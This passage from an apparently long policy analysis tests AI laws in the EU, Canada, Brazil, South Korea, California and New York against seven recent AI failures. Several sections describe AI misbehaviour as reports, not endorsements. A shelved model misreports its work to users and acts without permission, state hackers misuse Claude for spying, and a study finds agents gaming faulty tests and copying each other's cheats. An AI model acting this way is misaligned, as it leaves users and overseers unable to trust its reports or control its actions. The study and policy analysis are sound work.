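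Even if Parliament had passed the bill on the last day of its session in January 2025, the duties would not have applied until January 2027 at the earliest, about 11 months after the shooting, because of the government's two-year preparation period.

### Sorting by number of users

The DSA sorts online services by size. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The company must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to minors, mental health, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

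The argument for this test is that nobody has to predict the harm. When X added Grok, no legislator had listed "undressing strangers" as a use of AI, but X was already very large and so had a duty to look for such risks. The user count also indicates the possible scale of harm, which training compute does not. A nudification program on one laptop can humiliate a few classmates, while the same function on X produced millions of images in nine days.

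The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many people chat without searching the web, and that it is still an open question whether the designation covers the chat function. Snapchat is a discouraging precedent because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service.

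But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. A teenager who confides violent plans to ChatGPT may never trigger a search, so if the chat function is outside the designation, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT ranks news sites but not how it answers that teenager.

A threshold based on user numbers also misses small services that do concentrated harm. In October the ten leading nudification sites together had a little over 6 million visits from the EU. Even if each visit came from a different person, that would be about 13% of the threshold for a single platform. These sites exist to make the kind of images Grok made on request, yet the DSA's heaviest duties don't apply to them. The new ban in Article 5 of the AI Act does apply, because it has no size limit.

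Companies also report their own user numbers, and a service qualifies only once it is huge. By then its design is settled and people depend on it, so a regulator who finds a serious fault has fewer easy ways to fix it.

### The case for waiting for harm

Legislators who act after an event know what they are trying to prevent. When the Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it would have had to guess what a rule about image generators should cover, and might well have written one that burdened film studios and did not cover Grok. By March 2026 the Council and the Parliament had millions of examples and had seen which of X's restrictions failed, so they could write a rule that leaves most image tools alone.

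News coverage of victims also makes AI rules much easier to pass than an impact assessment does. The ban took effect 11 months after the flood of Grok images began. The high-risk duties, which rest on predictions, will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them. AIDA, which tried to cover most serious uses of AI in advance, died in committee after two and a half years.

A rule written in response to an event does not protect that event's victims. Copies of the Grok images will circulate for years regardless of Article 5. The new rule may also fit the event too closely, or fail to cover even that event, as with the bikini pictures. Bill C-34 deals with what chatbots say to people, so its list of content and behaviour is a poor guide to an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without saying anything harmful to anyone. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch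 makes a similar complaint about the attention on Grok in *Sexualized images on X*, arguing that the problem on the platform goes much further than one chatbot.

Waiting for harm before writing rules works worst for rare disasters. Consider two hypothetical harms, each with an expected toll of 1,000 victims a year. In the first, bad medical advice from chatbots injures 10 people at a time, 100 times a year. In the second, an epidemic that someone designs with AI has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people.

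- Medical advice: 100 × 10 = 1,000 victims a year.
- Epidemic: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 victims a year.

A legislature that waits for evidence would see about eight cases of bad advice in the first month, with some 80 people injured, and could then act. It would most likely see no epidemic for decades. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of none in 20 years is 82%, and during that time the lack of victims could be mistaken for proof that no rule was needed. The first evidence would be the disaster itself, and the legislature might not survive to act on it if the disaster were large enough or if people could not regain control of the system that caused it.

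Smaller events often come before a disaster, so legislators can respond to those instead of relying on prediction or waiting for the disaster itself. A journalist had written about Grok undressing women months before the flood of such images, and OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack. Most such warnings are not followed by a disaster, so a law that treated each one as a catastrophe would be unworkable. But a regulator can identify the serious ones only if somebody has to report them, and in California most of the reporting duties for frontier developers begin only after an injury or death.

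## The same failures tested against every scheme

The labels on AI laws are a poor guide to what the laws cover. It is more useful to check which laws would have required anybody to act on the same set of failures. This section uses seven varied, recent failures. OpenAI trained a model that failed its own tests, spies misused Claude, the US military used AI to choose targets, and AI agents copied each other's cheating. The other three are the biased ranking of job applicants, the Grok images, and ChatGPT's alleged part in the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

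A law covers a failure *before harm* if it requires somebody to look for that kind of failure, or reduce its risk, before anyone is harmed. It covers a failure *only after harm* if the first duty it imposes is to report or repair the damage. Even a law that covers a failure before harm may not have prevented it, because a company can assess a system and still miss the problem.

To compare the texts fairly, we assume that every law and bill is fully in force and that each failure happened where the text being tested applies. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would make most general chat assistants high-risk, and we assume that the Commission drops it.

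### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model could finish harder tasks without human help than earlier ones but had got worse in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services where that might be unsafe.

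Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had called the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's most aligned to date. An update can evidently be less safe than the model it replaces, which is a problem for laws such as California's that let the developer decide how much an update must change the model to require a new report.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, isn't known to have harmed anyone, so a test of realised impact has no known harm to assess. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents entered US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports don't connect the model with those incidents.

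Under the EU's rules for large models, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk of losing control of the model before selling it. Now that OpenAI has shelved the model, the duties continue on the Commission's reading of the AI Act, but its critics read the Act as no longer covering the model, even if employees go on using it. OpenAI's own rules start earlier. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment test that can block a model before employees use it.

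Three other schemes are also uncertain here:

- South Korea's safety duties would apply if the model's training passed 10^26 FLOP and the ministry found the other two conditions met. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figure.
- Brazil's bill would require OpenAI to check for systemic risk before selling the model, but OpenAI would make the first judgment on whether the risk was significant.
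- California and New York require a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, but only for catastrophic risks. A model that misreports its coding work would not normally pose one. The duty to report deception wouldn't apply either, because it concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and OpenAI's complaint was that this one misled users.

Canada's AIDA is the clearest case. It would have made OpenAI assess every reasonably foreseeable use before release. A user who relies on a false report that work is finished can easily lose money, which AIDA counted as harm.

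None of these laws specifies how honest a model must be. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standard, and a competitor with a lower standard could have released a similar model.

### Claude in a spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was behind the group. Claude did most of the work, people stepped in for a few important decisions, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the victims and the authorities.

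A list of uses can't deal with this. Nobody sold Claude for spying, so its intended purpose was harmless. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer who turns a general system to a high-risk use takes over the provider's duties. That rule works tolerably for a bakery chain that ranks job applicants, but a foreign intelligence service won't write the technical documentation those duties require.

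Only rules for the model's developer can help. The EU's help most clearly, because its Code of Practice names cyber offence as a risk that providers must always consider. California's and New York's come close. They require large developers to prepare only for catastrophic cyberattacks, and this campaign was far less severe, but the same safeguards might stop both. Since nobody died or was physically injured, the developer would not have had to report the campaign.

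South Korea's law would not have applied. In January 2026 its government believed that no model in the world met the conditions for high-performance AI, and that would include the Claude model from autumn 2025.

AIDA and Brazil's bill would require an assessment of such misuse, though it is somewhat unclear how far the duty to reduce it goes. AIDA counted only harm to individuals, but the direct victims here were organisations. Brazil's bill defines systemic risk by its effects on fundamental rights, so stolen personal data would count more clearly than stolen industrial secrets.

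### Maven and the exclusion of military uses

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

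Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but no public information establishes what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

The legal answer doesn't depend on what Claude did. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's act and Brazil's bill exclude systems for national defence. AIDA excluded anything under the control of Canada's defence minister, and the Canadian directive on automated decisions doesn't apply to the armed forces. Colorado and New York City regulate other kinds of decisions.

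Two cells are still open to argument. Anthropic also sells Claude to civilians, so it keeps its EU duties as the provider of a large model. Those duties arguably cover any serious danger the model poses, but they apply to the model and not to a targeting system that somebody else built around it. California's and New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the answer there could depend on whether the strike was lawful. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, and nobody outside can establish whether it did.

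Legislators left military AI out deliberately. The EU Act's preamble explains that international law is a more suitable framework for rules on lethal force, and the EU's member states keep responsibility for their own security. Those are fair reasons to put the rules elsewhere, but they don't lower the risk. Under these laws, a program that sorts CVs is subject to more requirements than one that helps choose bombing targets.

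### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. It appears mostly when agents work together, so unlike in the other cases, there may be no single model or product that failed.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents' instructions were not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the bad test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually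 labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each planned in writing beforehand. Most used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced the following results.

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
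| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

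Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. But in a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

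The cheating carried over to a second problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

The models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one. The experiments used only programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they can't show how often a chain of copied cheats starts in ordinary work.

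Even a low rate of solo cheating may be enough to start cheating in a group. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. A regulator who tested the model by itself would see a 7% failure rate and might well approve it.

It is hard to say who should be responsible for preventing this. The model's developer doesn't control the shared record. The business that built the record may have chosen a model that behaved well in tests, and whoever wrote the faulty test only made a mistake. The European Commission's draft would treat a group of cooperating agents as one system, which is a sensible start. But the group would be high-risk only if it had a listed use, and writing software isn't on the list.

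The EU's rules for large models might apply, since the Code of Practice lists collusion with other AI models among the tendencies providers should consider. But Vaid found the same effect in two small open models. Meta trained one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. South Korea's, California's and New York's thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's, and faulty code is far less serious than a catastrophe. AIDA and Brazil's bill have no compute threshold and could treat teams of agents as a foreseeable use, but a developer might reasonably answer that bad code threatens nobody's health, money or rights until someone relies on it.

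### Seven failures under nine schemes

In the table, a question mark means that lawyers could argue for a different answer.

| Scheme | Shelved model | Spying | Military targeting | Spreading cheating | Ranking applicants | Grok images | Chatbot and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk list | No | No | No | No? | Before | No | No |
| EU rules for large models | Before? | Before | No? | Before? | After? | After? | After? |
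| EU Digital Services Act | No | No | No | No | No | Before | Before? |
| Canada's AIDA (never passed) | Before | Before? | No | Before? | Before | Before | Before |
| Decision rules (Canadian directive, New York City, Colorado) | No | No | No | No | Before? | No | No |
| South Korea's act | Before? | No | No | No | Before? | No | No |
| Brazil's bill | Before? | Before? | No | Before? | Before | Before? | Before? |
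| California and New York State | Before? | Before? | No? | No | No | No | No |
| Rules that followed an event (EU image ban, Canada's Bill C-34) | No | No | No | No | No | Before | Before |

*Before = covered before harm. After = covered only after harm. No = not covered.*

The three "After?" cells come from the EU's duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Biased hiring and fake nudes could both be such breaches, but neither is among the risks that the Code of Practice names, so a provider may not have looked for them beforehand. The provider also has to find out that the incident happened, and the developer of a language model is unlikely to hear that a bakery's applicants got an unfair ranking. For Tumbler Ridge, the provider could dispute that its model led to the deaths.

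The Digital Services Act covers the chatbot case only if ChatGPT's designation as a search engine extends to ordinary chat. In New York City, whether the hiring tool is covered depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score, and in South Korea it depends on how seriously a manager reviews the ranking. Brazil's bill raises the same open questions in the last two columns as it does for the shelved model, because the developer of the chatbot or image tool would itself make the first assessment of systemic risk.

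AIDA and Brazil's bill do best, covering six of the seven failures before harm occurs. Their broad classes for general-purpose systems apply even if nobody predicted the use, but they would also burden many harmless assistants, and neither text is law. Of the 63 cells, 25 are some form of "Before", but only ten of those have no question mark, and six of the ten belong to bills that failed or haven't yet passed. The other four belong to EU rules, one of which, the high-risk list, imposes no duties until December 2027.

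### What incident databases can add

Seven chosen failures can show how the laws differ, but not how often each law misses such failures. Measuring that would require a large, representative collection of incidents sorted by legal class. The nearest attempt is *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese dataset that groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents and assigns each incident one of four risk levels based on the EU Act.

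The language model that assigned these levels matched the experts' answers in only 54% of test cases. If it was equally accurate across the whole collection, about 25,000 incidents have the wrong level. It worked from summaries of up to five news reports per incident, and journalists rarely mention what a provider's instructions said or whether an exception applied. The collection may be useful for following trends in types of harm, but legislators can't use it to determine what share of incidents the high-risk list catches.

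*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) selected 480 of 1,365 records in the public AI Incident Database and searched the reports for signs that companies had done what certain legal provisions require. It found no evidence in 77.1% of the 480 incidents of the monitoring after sale that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires.

That figure is not a rate of lawbreaking, because Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems and Mumtaz and colleagues did not sort the 480 incidents by legal class. Article 72's duties also haven't begun. The researchers excluded malicious misuse, which would rule out the spying campaign and probably the Grok images.

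In the study, 87.5% of incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the EU Act, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. The first group contains only 24 incidents. More importantly, the comparison is partly circular, because the way an incident came to light was part of the evidence used to assess monitoring. The fact that outsiders found 95% of the incidents is still informative, because most duties to report begin when the company knows something.

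Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested a legal category from outside AI law. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about *material* risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with company filings from before and after each one. For 950 of the incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democracy. Materiality is therefore a proxy that captures the company's losses much better than the public's.

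All these studies inherit the gaps in their sources. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass to get into a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and find it within scope. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so if a shocking chatbot answer had a 90% chance at each stage and a biased loan model had a 50% chance, the chatbot answer would have about a 53% chance of getting into the database and the loan model less than 2%.

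- Chatbot answer: 0.9^6 = 53% reach the database.
- Loan model: 0.5^6 = 1.6% reach it.

If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many chatbot cases.

Incident databases have known biases in where their reports come from and which harms they record. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, and that a few prolific volunteers supply many of the reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in another collection, AIAAIC. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a "sudden" event, which fits a car crash better than years of slightly unfair lending. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving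 children, warns that slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event.

Incident databases can include events that caused no harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor, records OpenAI's decision in August to pause work on GPT-6 Astra, although an AI wrote the summary. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public collections hold only what someone has published or volunteered, and that developers have little incentive to share their findings. A legislature that used such data to revise its list of risky uses would learn much more about American chatbots than about welfare software in a country whose newspapers don't cover it.

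### Why the schemes miss different failures

Some of the gaps in the table come from classifying the wrong thing. The EU list classifies systems by the purpose the seller states, so it misses spies and people who undress strangers in photos, who use the systems for purposes of their own. Rules on decisions about people miss every failure that doesn't involve such a decision. Nearly every scheme misses cheating that spreads among agents, because the laws classify a model, a product or a company, while the fault lies in how several agents share their work. To close gaps like these, the legislature would have to regulate something else as well, because changing a threshold won't close them.

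Other gaps come from timing. Product law applies from the point of sale, so it is unclear whether the AI Act covers the shelved model. California and New York cover internal use, but they require most incident reports only after a death or an injury. A reporting duty also can't start until the company notices the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it occurred, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have started running during that week. Earlier reporting duties would help only if companies also had a duty to monitor.

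The remaining gaps come from the schemes' use of proxies. Training-compute thresholds exclude small models in which cheating spreads just as readily. California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured excludes the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight, though that case would also fail the test for the kind of conduct involved. Human review takes a hiring tool out of South Korea's high-impact class whether or not the reviewer can spot bias. These gaps are the easiest to narrow, because a regulator can change a number or add a condition, but each change also brings in more systems that are harmless.

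Maven fits none of these explanations. The laws exclude it before any test applies.

### Combining two tests

A law can apply its heavy duties if a system meets either of two tests, or only if it meets both. In the invented country with 1,000 AI systems, 50 of them harmful, 35 of the harmful systems were on the list of uses and 30 met the million-user test. If the two tests are independent, so that a listed harmful system is no more or less likely to meet the user test than an unlisted one, then 70% × 60% × 50 = 21 harmful systems meet both. The same calculation for harmless systems gives an overlap of about 4.

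| Test | Systems covered | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems burdened |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | 150 | 15 | 115 |
| Million users | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Either test | 185 | 6 | 141 |
| Both tests | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| Longer list | 300 | 5 | 255 |

In this example, adding a second test of a different kind is a much better tradeoff than lengthening the list. Adding the user test as an alternative cuts the missed cases from 15 to 6 and burdens 26 more harmless systems, about three for each extra harmful one found. Lengthening the list catches slightly more harmful systems but burdens 140 more harmless ones, or 14 for each extra harmful one found.

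Using both tests is worthwhile only if they miss different harmful systems. If all 30 harmful systems above a million users were already on the list, adding the user test would find no new ones and would still add a burden. If the two tests overlapped as little as possible, together they would find all 50 harmful systems.

The EU's laws come close to that second situation for the seven failures. The high-risk list covers the ranking of applicants before harm occurs. The rules for large models cover the shelved model, the spying and perhaps the spreading cheating, and the Digital Services Act covers the Grok images and perhaps the chatbot. Each covers different failures, and together they reach six of the seven, although coverage of three of those six is contested. Nobody drew these failures at random, so six out of seven doesn't estimate the share of all AI failures that the laws cover. A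 company such as OpenAI may have to comply with all three sets of rules, even where they require similar assessments.

Requiring both tests has the opposite effect. In the invented country it spares nearly every harmless system but misses 29 of the 50 harmful ones, more than either test alone. South Korea takes this approach, counting a model as high-performance only if it meets three conditions. California does the same for its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with both a large model and high revenue.

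A legislature could also use the two combinations for different duties. It could require registration and incident reporting for the 185 systems that meet either test, and reserve audits and full assessments for the 25 that meet both. That would spare 137 harmless systems the expensive duties. But 23 harmful systems would also be exempt from them, and the regulator would have to identify those systems from the reports, ideally before they cause harm.
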